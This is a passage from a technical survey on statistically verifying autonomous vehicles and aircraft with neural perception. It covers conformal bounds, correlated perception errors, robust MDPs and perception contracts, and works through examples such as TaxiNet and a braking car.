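The paper checks the theorem on 2,400 simulated datasets. At 99% confidence, the theorem allows 24 of them to fall short of the stated coverage, and five did. The paper also acknowledges that exact conformance "cannot be certified from finite data" and that, if an engineer designs test runs to exercise the system as thoroughly as possible, the guarantee applies to runs designed that way and not to ordinary operation.

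One-step guarantees learned from samples can be extended over many steps if the probability is over fresh noise at each step instead of over a randomly drawn state. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) gives a one-step guarantee of this kind that holds from any state in a certain safe set. It assumes that the disturbances are independent and follow the same distribution at every step, so the guarantee applies again after each one. A gust of wind that lasts for several steps would violate this assumption.

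A Lipschitz constant, which limits how sharply a condition can change between nearby states, removes the exceptions. If the condition failed badly in one state, it would also fail in enough neighbouring states to exceed the permitted share. In a square with sides of length 1, a violation rate of 1% under uniform sampling means that every state is within about 0.1 of one that satisfies the condition. With a Lipschitz constant of 4, requiring a margin of 0.4 at the samples is then enough for the condition to hold throughout the square. In six dimensions, the distance rises to 0.46 and the margin to 1.9. Samari and colleagues give the general form, in which the confidence level is the only probabilistic qualification left.

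### Conformal prediction

For perception, engineers often use conformal prediction instead, which gives a similar guarantee. It uses a network's errors on a set of labelled images to compute an error bound for the next image.

Suppose a network estimates the distance to an obstacle, and an engineer has 99 labelled images that weren't used to train it. She sorts the network's 99 errors by size and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.8 metres. The error on the next image is then at most 0.8 metres with probability at least 90%. The only assumption is that the old images and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 images is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, and it is within the bound whenever its rank is 90 or lower. In general, with n images and a permitted miss rate of α, she takes the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded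 up. She doesn't need to know how the network works or how its errors are distributed.

The 90% is an average over both the new images and the draw of the 99 images, so some datasets give a bound that covers 93% of new images and others one that covers 87%. An engineer who wants 95% confidence that her own bound covers at least 90% can use the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th, which gives her a PAC guarantee. Lützow and colleagues mention conformal calibration as an alternative to their scenario bounds. Conformal calibration can reach the same average coverage, but with more variation from one dataset to the next.

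The other average, taken over images, is the one that weakens verification. The two outermost bands of the taxiway, where errors are most dangerous, account for 9.2% of the images in the TaxiNet test set, so a bound with 90% coverage could fail on every one of those images.

### Why no method covers every input

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional Validity of Inductive Conformal Predictors*, and Lei and Wasserman (2014), in *Distribution-free Prediction Bands for Non-parametric Regression*, proved that no useful method can guarantee 90% coverage at each individual input for all distributions. If a method guarantees coverage of 1 − α at every input, whatever the distribution, then its error bound is infinite with probability at least 1 − α at nearly every input that has zero probability of occurring exactly. Practically all camera images are such inputs.

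As in the argument about the two warehouse robots, we compare two worlds. They differ only in a neighbourhood of an image x, small enough that the calibration images almost certainly miss it. The network's errors there are tiny in the first world and 1,000 metres in the second. The data look alike in both worlds, so the method gives the same bounds. For its guarantee to hold in the second world, the bound at x must be at least 1,000 metres about 90% of the time, and the same is then true in the first. The argument works for any distance, however large, which means the bound at x must be infinite about 90% of the time. For a detector that answers "obstacle" or "nothing", the equivalent of an infinite bound is a set that contains both answers.

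Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Distribution-free Conditional Predictive Inference*, examined a compromise that requires 90% coverage on every group of inputs that makes up at least 1% of the total. A crude way for the engineer to get this is to ask for 99.9% coverage overall. The bound then fails on at most 0.1% of all inputs, so even if all the failures fall into one such group, they make up at most a tenth of it. Coverage that high requires at least 999 images and a bound close to the largest error she has seen. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better without further assumptions.

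Labelled images alone therefore can't establish a perception bound that holds for each individual state. This limit applies to any method, not only current ones, however many images it uses.

### What bins recover

The impossibility concerns single inputs, so it doesn't rule out coverage for a bin of states, which has a probability above zero. The engineer can sort her images into bins by true distance and calibrate each bin separately. This gives her 90% average coverage within each bin and one error bound for each abstract state, which is the form a perception model needs.

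Each bin needs at least 99 images of its own for a bound with 99% coverage, and at least 999 for 99.9%. Neither of TaxiNet's outermost bins has 999, so their bounds at 99.9% would be infinite. Within a bin, the guarantee still holds only on average, and the bound may fail every time at the far edge. The abstract model tracks the true bin, but the car has only the network's estimate, which isn't enough to determine which bound currently applies.

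The chance of violating a single-image bound also accumulates over a run, as it does for the one-step violations. The usual remedy is again to sample whole runs. The engineer records the largest error in each of 99 runs and takes the 90th smallest of these maxima, which bounds the error at every step of a new run with probability 90%. The drawback is that the worst place on the route determines the bound for the whole route.

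In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) let the error bound vary with the system's state, where earlier methods let it vary with time, and they choose the bounds to suit the safety proof that uses them. On a mountain car, this gave tighter safety guarantees than the earlier bounds. A bound calibrated on recorded runs holds for the controller that produced them. If an engineer uses the result to improve the controller, the car will visit other states, and she has to record new runs before claiming the same coverage.

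## Perception errors that persist and environments that change

Most perception models assume that the chance of an error depends only on the current abstract state. Under this assumption, a detector that misses 10% of frames misses ten in a row with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all the misses instead come from low sun that blinds the camera throughout one approach in ten, the detector still misses 10% of frames, so a table of miss rates looks the same. But the probability of ten misses in a row is now 10%.

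Many detectors probably fall somewhere in between. In the simplest model with memory, a two-state Markov chain, the chance of a miss depends on whether the detector missed the previous frame. The overall miss rate is 10% in every row of this table:

| Chance of a miss right after a miss | Average length of a series of misses | Probability of ten misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 frames | 1 in 10 billion |
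| 50% | 2 frames | 1 in 5,120 |
| 90% | 10 frames | 3.9% |
| 100% | the whole approach | 10% |

In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) used such chains to simulate missed detections in a car that follows another vehicle to a red light. They varied how often the car detected the vehicle and how long the gaps in detection lasted. More frequent detection reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The length of the gaps mattered much more, and with short gaps the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate.

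Short gaps can be dangerous. In another test, a pedestrian stepped into the road, and the software detected the pedestrian but then kept losing track of them. When this happened in about half of the frames, the car could not estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake.

### What an interval has to contain

The transfer argument for interval MDPs assumed that the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current concrete state. It also works without this assumption if the intervals meet a stronger condition. Let h be the whole history of a run that has reached bin s, and let μₕ be the true distribution over next bins given that history. Then

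p(k+1, h) ≥ Σ μₕ(s′) · V(k, s′) ≥ V(k+1, s),

provided that μₕ lies inside the intervals for s, whatever the history h.

Memory alone therefore does not break the guarantee. Krak, T'Joens and De Bock (2019), in *Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains*, proved a related result for models without choices. The highest and lowest probabilities of ever reaching a set of states are the same whether the true process follows one fixed transition table or depends on its entire past, as long as the probabilities at every step stay within the allowed set. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) cites a similar result for decision processes with a time limit, where the adversary gains nothing by changing the probabilities at each visit instead of fixing them once. The guarantee therefore covers an unknown condition that lasts for the whole run if its error rates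 lie inside the intervals.

A dataset pooled over all conditions usually gives intervals that fail this test. In the glare example, a large pooled dataset might give an interval from 0.08 to 0.12 for the miss rate, but after one miss the true probability of another is 1. Widening the interval helps little. With an upper limit of 0.5, the model's upper bound on the probability of ten misses in a row is about 0.1%, a hundredth of the true value. The limit would have to be about 0.79 for that bound to reach the true 10%. To satisfy the condition for every history, it would have to be 1, and the model would then guarantee nothing about the detector.

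The guarantee of Cleaveland and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because they define the detection probability as a function of the current state alone.

### Counting drives instead of frames

Persistent errors also make the intervals less reliable as estimates of the average. A Clopper-Pearson interval requires independent draws, but frames from one drive are not independent because they share the same weather, road and obstacle.

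Suppose an engineer has 200 frames from one bin, ten from each of 20 drives, and each drive has a 10% chance of glare that causes misses in all ten of its frames. She sees no misses with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%. With 200 independent frames and the same miss rate, this would happen less than once in a billion datasets. If she computes a 95% upper limit on the miss rate as though the frames were independent, it falls below the true rate of 10% whenever at most one drive had glare, which happens in 39% of datasets rather than 5%.

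Survey statisticians handle such clusters with an effective sample size. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to language-model tests in which many prompts come from the same template, but the formula also fits frames and drives:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ).

Here n is the number of frames, m is the number of frames per drive, and ρ is the correlation between two frames of the same drive. For the 200 frames, the effective sample size is 105 at ρ = 0.1, 36 at ρ = 0.5, and 20 at ρ = 1, or one per drive. Cleaveland and colleagues compute their intervals from 181,000 frames taken from 500 simulated drives, so their effective sample size could be far smaller than 181,000.

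*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* describes putting this number into a binomial formula as a heuristic. The engineer also has to know ρ, and a test without misses contains no information about it.

She can avoid both problems by counting each drive once. If she picks one frame at random from each drive, she has 20 independent draws and can use the Clopper-Pearson formula as before. With no misses, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%, instead of the 1.5% she would get by counting frames. She can also use all the frames and count the drives that contain at least one miss. If every drive supplies the same number of frames, the share of such drives is at least the miss rate, so an upper limit on the share also bounds the miss rate. To reach 1.5%, she needs about 200 drives without a miss.

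This gives her a sound interval for the average, but the average is still the wrong quantity for a model that multiplies miss rates. To bound the probability of a crash directly, she can count the drives in which the network misses the obstacle at 40, 30 and 20 metres. Each drive is a single trial, and the misses within it may depend on each other in any way. However, she can no longer reduce the number of drives by multiplying miss rates, so a bound of one in a million again takes about three million drives.

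The drives themselves may also be dependent. Twenty drives on the same sunny afternoon are effectively one observation of the weather.

### Adding causes and memory to the model

If the engineer knows the cause of persistent errors, she can make it part of the abstract state. With separate bins for glare and no glare, the miss rates in the example become 1 and 0, and the model correctly makes ten misses in a row as probable as glare. She then needs to know how often glare occurs. If she leaves that to the adversary, it will always choose glare, and her guarantee will cover only approaches without glare.

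Each added condition also leaves fewer frames for each table row. In the earlier example, 10,000 frames in 50 bins gave an upper limit of 3.4% for bins without misses. Splitting each bin by twelve combinations of weather and lighting produces 600 rows with about 17 frames each and raises that limit to 42%, even if all the frames are independent.

*The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for automated driving, also calls for an explicit link between errors in single frames and dangerous sequences of errors. This link can vary with conditions. In the paper's example, rain could cause the car to misplace an oncoming vehicle in several successive frames. The car then misjudges the vehicle's speed and turns left in front of it.

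When the cause of the errors is unknown, a model can instead make the chance of an error depend on earlier errors. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, fitted such a model to 1,000 recorded 20-second street scenes. They divided the car's surroundings into zones by 30-degree sectors and 10-metre distance steps, and distinguished four levels of visibility. For each combination of zone and visibility, the chance of detecting an object depends on whether the system detected it in the previous frame. Some combinations contain few objects or none, so the model smooths its estimates across neighbouring zones, and a zone without data takes the average of its neighbours. That is reasonable for simulation, but a zone's true error rate can be higher than this average, so the model isn't conservative.

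A model with one frame of memory may also underestimate the chance of a long run of misses. Suppose the network never recognises 1% of obstacles, such as overturned lorries, and misses each frame of the others independently with probability 1/11. The overall miss rate is again 10%, and the chance of a miss right after a miss is 18%. The model reproduces both figures but puts the probability of ten misses in a row at 1 in 46 million, when the true probability is 1 in 100.

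For the braking car, the engineer can avoid this error by recording how many misses have already occurred. She needs the miss rate at 40 metres, the miss rate at 30 metres among approaches with a miss at 40, and the miss rate at 20 metres among approaches with misses at both. The product of these three rates is, by the definition of conditional probability, the probability of three misses, whether or not the misses are independent. The last rate is hard to estimate because few approaches may have misses at both 40 and 30 metres. If every miss rate is 1% and the misses happen to be independent, only one approach in 10,000 does. She would need about four million approaches to collect 408 of these, the number used for each bin in the earlier calculation.

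### Verifying each condition separately

A middle course is to model a few conditions separately and then reason about every order in which they might occur. Watson and colleagues call a condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps a scenario, and they give each condition its own confusion matrix. For every scenario they compute a vector b, which contains the probability of an error from each starting state, and a matrix A, which contains the probabilities of ending in each safe state. Two scenarios in sequence have the error vector

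b₁ + A₁ b₂,

because the system either fails in the first or survives it and fails in the second.

They applied this to TaxiNet, the taxiing network, with separate tables for bright and dark images. Each scenario lasts 20 steps, and the aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight, with a probability of at least 90%. An error means that it strays too far from the line or turns too far away from it. These are the worst-case error probabilities:

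| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Probability of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled | Pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled model draws from the mixed dataset at every step, as if the lighting could change with each image. Its error probability is ten times too high for an aircraft that taxis in bright light and far too low for one that taxis in the dark.

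If the engineer doesn't know the order of conditions in advance, she can use a proof rule. She first chooses a condition φ on how the probability is spread over the safe states. For each scenario, she then has to show that whenever the starting distribution satisfies φ,

- the probability of an error in that scenario is at most ε, and
- the distribution over final states, among runs without an error, satisfies φ again.

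Any sequence of k scenarios therefore has an error probability of at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, because at least a fraction 1 − ε of the remaining runs completes each scenario without error, and the next scenario starts from a distribution that satisfies φ.

Watson and colleagues illustrate the rule with two safe states. A scenario leads to an error with probability 0.2 from state 1 and 0.1 from state 2, and φ is the condition that neither state has a probability above 0.7. The worst starting distribution that φ allows gives state 1 a probability of 0.7, so the error probability is at most 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. The paper states a bound of 0.15, which is too low. After this scenario, 58% of the runs without an error are in state 1 and 42% are in state 2, so φ still holds. It also holds if state 2 starts with a probability of 0.7 instead. The probability of an error over three such scenarios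 in a row is therefore at most 1 − 0.83³, or 43%.

For TaxiNet, the rule works with ε = 0.306 for any sequence of bright and dark scenarios. The bound is 52% after two scenarios and 97% after ten, so it proves very little about a long taxi route. The bound is this high partly because the network performs badly in the dark. With bright scenarios alone, Watson and colleagues could use ε = 0.01, which gives a bound of 10% after ten scenarios.

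Their other case is a simulated racing car with a laser scanner, whose scenarios are left bends, right bends and straight segments of up to 30 steps. From a good starting position, the car fails with probability 6.9% on four right bends and 33.8% on four left bends. For tracks with any mixture of segments, the rule needs an ε of at least 0.74. Without left bends, 0.13 is enough, but the bound for four segments is still 43%, which is loose because it covers every order. However, the engineer needs data only for each kind of segment, not for each track. Computing the vectors and matrices took 80 seconds for TaxiNet and 361 seconds for the car, and the engineer can then combine them into any sequence with little computation.

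On straight segments alone, the computed error probability is exactly zero for any number of segments. Like all the other figures, this one is based on the assumption that observed frequencies are the true probabilities. The team tested the car's network on 1,000 simulated observations per state and segment type, and an output that never appeared among them could still have a probability of 0.3%.

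Watson and colleagues assume that the condition and the abstract state fully determine the probabilities of the network's outputs, so within a scenario, errors are still independent from step to step, given the state. If a tyre mark causes the network to make errors along a whole stretch of dark taxiway, their model has the same defect as the pooled one.

The rule also requires that the order of conditions doesn't depend on the system's state. The condition φ describes the average over all surviving runs, but an aircraft that has already veered left may be the one that turns into the sun. An interval MDP whose intervals include both the bright and the dark rates would cover this case, because the adversary may choose the lighting anew in every state. The bound would be looser, since the adversary could also switch between bright and dark at every step. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen,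 Badings and colleagues, 2024) calls models "rectangular" when the adversary's choices in different states are independent. Linking the choices would make the model more realistic but much harder to solve. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024) proves that the general problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for it.

### Environments that nobody sampled

All these remedies need data from every condition in which the system will operate. Bright images alone cannot bound the miss rate at night, however many there are, because a network that fails on every dark image would produce the same data. An engineer also cannot tell from the images alone that a condition is missing. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) makes this point about economic studies, where an analyst cannot tell from a sample whether it missed groups in the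 population, and so has to know how the data were collected.

To carry a bound over to a new environment, the engineer must assume a limit on how much that environment differs from the old one. One common measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A miss is an event, so if the distance between the old and new distributions of images in a bin is at most d, the miss rate in that bin rises by at most d.

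A robust MDP can include this assumption directly. It allows every distribution within a chosen distance of the estimated one, instead of giving each transition a separate interval. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) lists interval MDPs and models of this type, which use twice the total variation distance, as special cases of the same general form. To find the worst distribution, the model checker moves probability d from the best outcomes to the worst one. Suppose the estimated probabilities are 0.76 for a correct output, 0.20 for a small error and 0.04 for a large one, and the chances of staying safe afterwards are 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60. With d = 0.05, the checker moves 0.05 from correct outputs to large errors, and the overall chance of staying safe falls from 0.966 to 0.947.

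For the braking car, adding 0.05 to each of the three upper limits on the miss rates raises the bound on the probability of a crash from 2.4% to 4.1%.

This calculation is valid only if the distance limit holds after every history. Suppose the new environment differs from the old one only in that fog blinds the camera throughout an additional 5% of approaches. The average miss rate in each bin rises by at most five percentage points, but the crash probability may rise by almost as much, because the same fog causes all three misses. The engineer can cover this case by applying the distance to whole approaches instead of single images. A crash is also an event, so its probability rises by at most d, and the bound becomes 2.4% + 5% = 7.4%, regardless of how the misses depend on each other.

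The remaining problem is estimating the distance d. A measured difference in performance only shows that the distance is at least that large. TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 37 percentage points lower on dark images than on bright ones, so the distance between the two sets is at least 0.37. Adding 0.37 to each of the braking car's miss rates gives a crash bound of 32%. The true distance between day and night images is probably close to 1, since a simple brightness threshold can tell nearly all of them apart. At a distance of 1, the bound is useless even for a network that works equally well day and night.

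Comparing the network's outputs instead of the images avoids this problem, because it ignores differences that don't affect the network. But it requires labelled images from the new environment, which the engineer can use to compute new intervals directly, without d.

She can determine d without such images if only the mix of known conditions changes. For example, if the share of night drives rises from 10% to 15%, the distance between the old and new distributions of drives is at most 0.05, which she could establish from a delivery schedule and a table of sunset times. For a new city, a new camera or a kind of weather missing from the data, d is a matter of judgement.

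The engineer can then work backward to find the largest change for which the guarantee still holds. If the braking car is allowed to crash in at most 5% of approaches and the old bound is 2.4%, the distance between the old and new distributions of approaches must not exceed 0.026. She has to test in the new environment to find out whether the actual change is within that limit.

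## Proving safety from a contract on perception, then testing the contract

An engineer can also start by working out how accurate perception must be for the car to be safe. This condition is called the perception contract. She then proves that the car is safe whenever the contract holds, and tests how often the network meets it. Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* illustrates the idea with a speedometer. A driver who knows the speedometer is never off by more than 5 miles per hour can avoid speeding by keeping its reading at least 5 below the limit.

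Unless the braking car has already stopped, it takes an image when it is 15 to 25 metres from the obstacle. If the network detects the obstacle there, the car stops 10 to 20 metres from it. So the contract "the network detects every obstacle at 15 to 25 metres" is enough to prove that the car stays more than 5 metres away, whatever the network does at 40 and 30 metres. The proof doesn't need a miss rate, and the engineer can test the contract with labelled images from that single distance bin.

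### A safe range for every estimate

In 2022, Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, turned this idea into a procedure. Their main example is a simulated electric car in a lane 4 metres wide. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in each image, and further software estimates the car's distance d from the lane centre and its heading error ψ. A controller steers by these two numbers. The procedure has six steps:

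1. Prove that the car would be safe with perfect perception. The proof uses an invariant, a property that every step preserves. Here, the tracking error √(d² + ψ²), with d in metres and ψ in radians, never grows. It starts at 1.23 or less, so the car can't reach the lane boundary at 2 metres.
2. Divide the combinations of distance and heading into cells. The team tried grids of 40, 80 and 160.
3. In each cell, use linear regression to predict the network's average estimate from the true values. This captures any systematic bias.
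4. Compute the distance from the predicted estimate to the nearest estimate that would make the controller break the invariant, taking the worst state in the cell. Choose a radius just below that distance.
5. Build a perception model M that allows, in each state x, every estimate within the radius of the predicted one. Put M into the loop in place of the camera and the network, and prove that the invariant holds.
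6. On new images, measure how often the network's estimate lies inside M(x).

Leaving the heading aside, suppose the car is 1 metre left of the centre and the network places it 0.9 metres left on average. An estimate to the right of the centre would make the car steer further left. The nearest such estimate is 0.9 metres from the average, so the model allows estimates from just above 0 to just below 1.8 metres left.

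The proof in step 5 follows from the choice of radius, since every estimate in M(x) preserves the invariant. The team also ran CBMC, a program checker, on the controller's C code, because code can differ from the equations behind it. To carry the result over to the real car, they would need one more fact. In the notation of the braking car, with sensor g and network h, it is

h(g(x, w)) ∈ M(x) for every state x and every environment w.

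This is the condition for a conservative perception model. In the interval models of earlier sections, the range of behaviour the model allows is set from data, and the analysis yields a degree of safety. Here the safety requirement sets that range, and the result is the share of real behaviour that falls within it.

Hsieh and colleagues don't try to prove the last condition, for two reasons. A proof would be at least as hard as verifying the neural network, which was too large for existing tools. It would also require equations for how light, road surface and weather affect the image. Nobody has a complete list of these influences, so in their view "it does not make sense to prove anything mathematically about" the sensor. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, offers statistical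 evidence instead.

In several of the 160 cells, the network's estimates lay inside the model more than 90% of the time. Each cell had at least 300 test images, so by Hoeffding's inequality the true share in any one cell is, with 90% confidence, at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured share. For 90% confidence in all 160 cells at once, the margin would be 11.1 points.

Near the middle of the lane, where the car is safest, the share was close to zero. If the car in the example is 10 centimetres left of the centre and the bias is still 10 centimetres, the average estimate is exactly 0 and no positive radius is safe. The invariant is too strict there, because almost any perception error makes a tiny tracking error grow. When the team required only that the tracking error stay below 1.27, the gap in the middle disappeared. Coverage remained poor in the dangerous states where the car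 is far from the centre and points outward. It improved with finer grids and when the test images showed only one type of road instead of three.

The second example is a robot that drives between crop rows 76 centimetres apart. It must stay within 38 centimetres of the middle and within 30 degrees of the row direction. Its network, controller and dynamics differ from the car's, and the images show three growth stages of corn and two of tobacco. On grids of 25, 100 and 400 cells, coverage followed the same pattern. It was low where the tracking error is near zero and in the two corners where the robot points outward.

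### Contracts with more flexible shapes

A ball around the average estimate may exclude harmless estimates. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) therefore allows any condition on pairs of true and estimated values that a decision tree can express. A learning program proposes a tree that accepts all the harmless estimates in the training data. A solver then searches for a pair that the tree accepts but that would break the invariant. If the solver finds one, the learning program adds it as a negative example and proposes a new tree.

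One of the resulting contracts applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the centre and turned towards it. If the errors in distance and heading add up to less than 0.163, the heading error must be below 0.132 radians (about 7.6 degrees). The contract allows larger sums under a further condition. It sets no limit in the opposite direction, where errors only make the car steer harder towards the centre.

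Astorga and colleagues used 24,144 simulated images and relaxed the invariant near the lane centre. In 30 of 40 regions, every training image led to a harmless steering command. On test images from those regions, the new contracts classified 99.9% of estimates correctly on average, compared with 96.4% for the balls. In the worst of these regions, the figures were 99.0% and 71.4%.

In the other ten regions, some training images led to commands that break the invariant, so no valid contract can cover everything the network does there. The new contracts still classified about 96% of estimates correctly, but that figure includes harmful estimates they correctly rejected, so it isn't the share of estimates that satisfy the contract. The safety theorem requires the network to satisfy the contract in every state the car can reach, so it doesn't apply to a car that can enter one of these regions.

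The proof also has a small gap. The solver sometimes returned only false counterexamples, caused by rounding and approximated trigonometric functions. In those cases Astorga and colleagues accepted the contract, but they acknowledge that they had not strictly proved it safe.

The crop robot experiment used 7,733 images and produced contracts for all 25 regions. In 14 of these regions, all the training images were harmless. On images from 400 simulated drives, the contracts classified 100% of estimates correctly in those 14 regions and 99.5% in the other 11.

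### Removing environments until the proof succeeds

M must be small enough to prove that the system won't crash, but large enough that the network rarely violates it. If no size works for all weather and lighting, the engineer can restrict the conditions in which the system may operate. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) automates this for an aircraft that lands by camera. The aircraft starts 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point and must stay inside a series of shrinking boxes.

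Their algorithm samples images and fits M so that it contains a chosen share of the network's estimates. It then computes every position the aircraft could reach under M. If some of these lie outside the boxes, the algorithm splits the set of starting positions, removes the lighting conditions with the largest errors, and fits M again. It stops when it has proved that the aircraft stays inside the boxes or when the aircraft is certain to leave them.

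After 12 rounds, the algorithm had a proof for the remaining conditions, and 92.4% of sampled estimates conformed to M. It had excluded most very dark and very bright scenes, and some scenes in normal daylight where glare from a low sun hid the runway markings. With the sun at the same height, the network worked in darker surroundings. In 30 random simulated landings under the permitted conditions, the aircraft always stayed inside the boxes, though one path left the region computed in the proof. Under the excluded conditions, 8 of 10 landings failed.

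Li and colleagues conclude from 40,000 samples that the true conformance rate is at least 90%, with 99.9% confidence. They use Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes the contract was fixed in advance. Their algorithm fits the contract M to those same samples, so the stated confidence is not strictly justified. In the simulated landings, which are a separate check, 98.6% of the estimates conformed.

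Another test used a drone that flies through a series of gates in fog and changing light. Its perception was so erratic that the target was only 70% conformance, and the measured conformance was 72.4%. All 20 simulated flights under the permitted conditions were safe, while 19 of 20 flights under other conditions were unsafe.

In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) extend the method from safety to stability. They want to prove that the aircraft's deviation from its planned path shrinks to about 3.6 metres and stays there. They use simulated images and Google Earth views of Heathrow and O'Hare. They state a theorem that the algorithm returns a valid contract, which by their definition requires every estimate to conform, but the algorithm ensures this only for a chosen share of samples.

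### From the estimate back to the truth

A contract of this kind starts from the true state, which a moving vehicle doesn't know. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) instead use an inverse contract, which takes an estimate and returns a region that should contain the true value. They trained a small network to produce such regions for a real quadcopter looking for its landing pad. The quadcopter lands if the region fits in a box of 10 by 10 by 5 centimetres. Otherwise, it flies closer and measures again.

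With this method, the quadcopter landed correctly in 10 of 10 trials. Without it, the quadcopter relied on its first measurement and landed correctly in 1 of 10. The true position lay outside the region in 0.19% of test measurements. Sun and colleagues report about 300 measurements per test, but a single failure in 300 would be 0.33%, which is above the reported rate. When they changed the camera's buffer setting so that images arrived later, the failure rate rose to as much as 11.05%.

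*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses an inverse contract to correct perception in a simulated car that follows another vehicle. For each state estimate, a trained network generates a set of states the car might actually be in. The controller then acts as if the car were in the riskiest one. For example, if an estimated gap of 30 metres could mean a true gap of anywhere from 22 to 33 metres, the controller brakes as if the gap were 22 metres.

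They prove that this keeps the car safe if the set always contains the true state and any command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. The second condition is plausible for the gap ahead, since braking hard enough for a short gap is also hard enough for a long one. It fails for steering if distance from the lane centre measures the risk, as in one of their examples. A sharp right turn keeps a car at the left edge in the lane but can push a car near the right edge out of it, even though the second car is closer to the centre.

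The first condition held for 91.2% of the test data. Miao and colleagues ran 54 scenarios with different roads, controllers and weather, most of it deliberately severe. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54. With the real networks, it was safe in nine. The correction kept it safe in 33 of the other 45 and added 2.8% to the driving time on average. In the 12 scenarios that still failed, they found that the true state had fallen outside the set. They expect any method that learns the contract from data to have this problem.

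### Why a 95% conformance rate doesn't make a 95% safe system

A contract gives the engineer an exact proof, apart from solver errors, and a single unproved statement about perception that labelled images can refute. She can test that statement without driving the car, and a violation shows her where perception needs work. If the contract holds in every state, it remains valid when she changes the controller, whereas she would have to measure a conformance rate again.

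The rate also says little about safety by itself:

| System | Conformance on sampled data | Conformance during runs | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing aircraft | 92.4% | 98.6% | 30 of 30 |
| Racing drone | 72.4% | 93.6% | 20 of 20 |
| Car with corrected perception | 91.2% | not reported | 42 of 54 |
| Quadcopter | 99.8% | not reported | 10 of 10 |

The drone had the lowest conformance rate and no failures, while the car had a much higher rate and failed in 12 scenarios. The tasks differ in difficulty, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but simple arithmetic shows why a higher conformance rate doesn't have to mean fewer failures.

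The proof covers only runs in which every frame conforms to the contract. Suppose 95% of frames conform and each run has 20 frames. The proof then covers 95% of runs if all the violations occur in the same 5% of runs, 36% (0.95²⁰) if violations are independent, and none if every run contains exactly one violation. The system may be safer than the proof can show, because many violations are harmless.

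A run is safe until its first violation, so the union bound gives the engineer a system-level guarantee even if violations depend on each other. If v is the average violation rate over the T frames of a run, then

P(the run becomes unsafe) ≤ T · v.

Here v must be the rate over the frames that the finished system encounters in operation. If the engineer instead samples states and conditions uniformly, she needs a number c such that no group of them occurs more than c times as often in operation as in her sample. The bound is then c · T · v, where v is the rate in her sample.

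In the 30 simulated landings, 410 of about 30,000 estimates violated the contract. T · v is therefore about 14 per landing, which is useless as a bound on a probability. To guarantee that at least 95% of landings are safe, the engineer would need a violation rate of at most 0.005%. Establishing that rate with 95% confidence would take about 60,000 independent frames without a violation. The 30 safe landings are more informative. From them, the engineer can conclude directly, with the same confidence, that at most 9.5% of landings under those conditions fail.

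The per-frame violation rate is far more useful when safety depends on few frames. The braking car's contract concerns one image per approach, so a violation rate of 5% means that at most 5% of approaches fail, provided the test images match the distances and conditions on the road. The quadcopter also lands using a single measurement, but it selects that measurement because the region is small. If only 5% of measurements produce a region small enough for landing, an overall failure rate of 0.19% could mean a rate as high as 3.8% among those measurements, since they could include all the failures.

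A proof that tolerates occasional violations also helps. Suppose the engineer can show that a car recovers from any single bad estimate and becomes unsafe only after two in a row. A run of 20 frames has 19 pairs of neighbouring frames, so if each frame has at most a 5% chance of a violation whatever happened before, the probability of two in a row is at most 19 × 0.05², or 4.75%. This is again an interval model, in which perception meets the contract with a probability of at least 95% and may otherwise return anything. The bound fails when errors persist from frame to frame.

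## Tests used where no proof is available

An engineer who cannot prove that her abstract model is conservative can still test it. If she records even one behaviour outside the model, it isn't conservative, but she can't prove that it is by recording any finite number of behaviours inside it. The tests differ in how likely they are to expose a bad model and in what she may conclude if the model passes.

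### Checking recorded runs against the model

The most direct test uses held-out runs, which the engineer records but doesn't use to build the model. She replaces each state with its bin and checks whether the model contains every step. If 1,000 independent runs all pass, she can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of runs under the same conditions contain a step that the model lacks.

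This inclusion test ignores probabilities. Suppose the braking car's model caps the miss rate at 0.1 for distances of 15 to 25 metres, but the true rate is 0.5. Every run still passes, because the model has transitions for both a miss and a detection. A model that allows every step would also pass, though it would be useless for proving safety.

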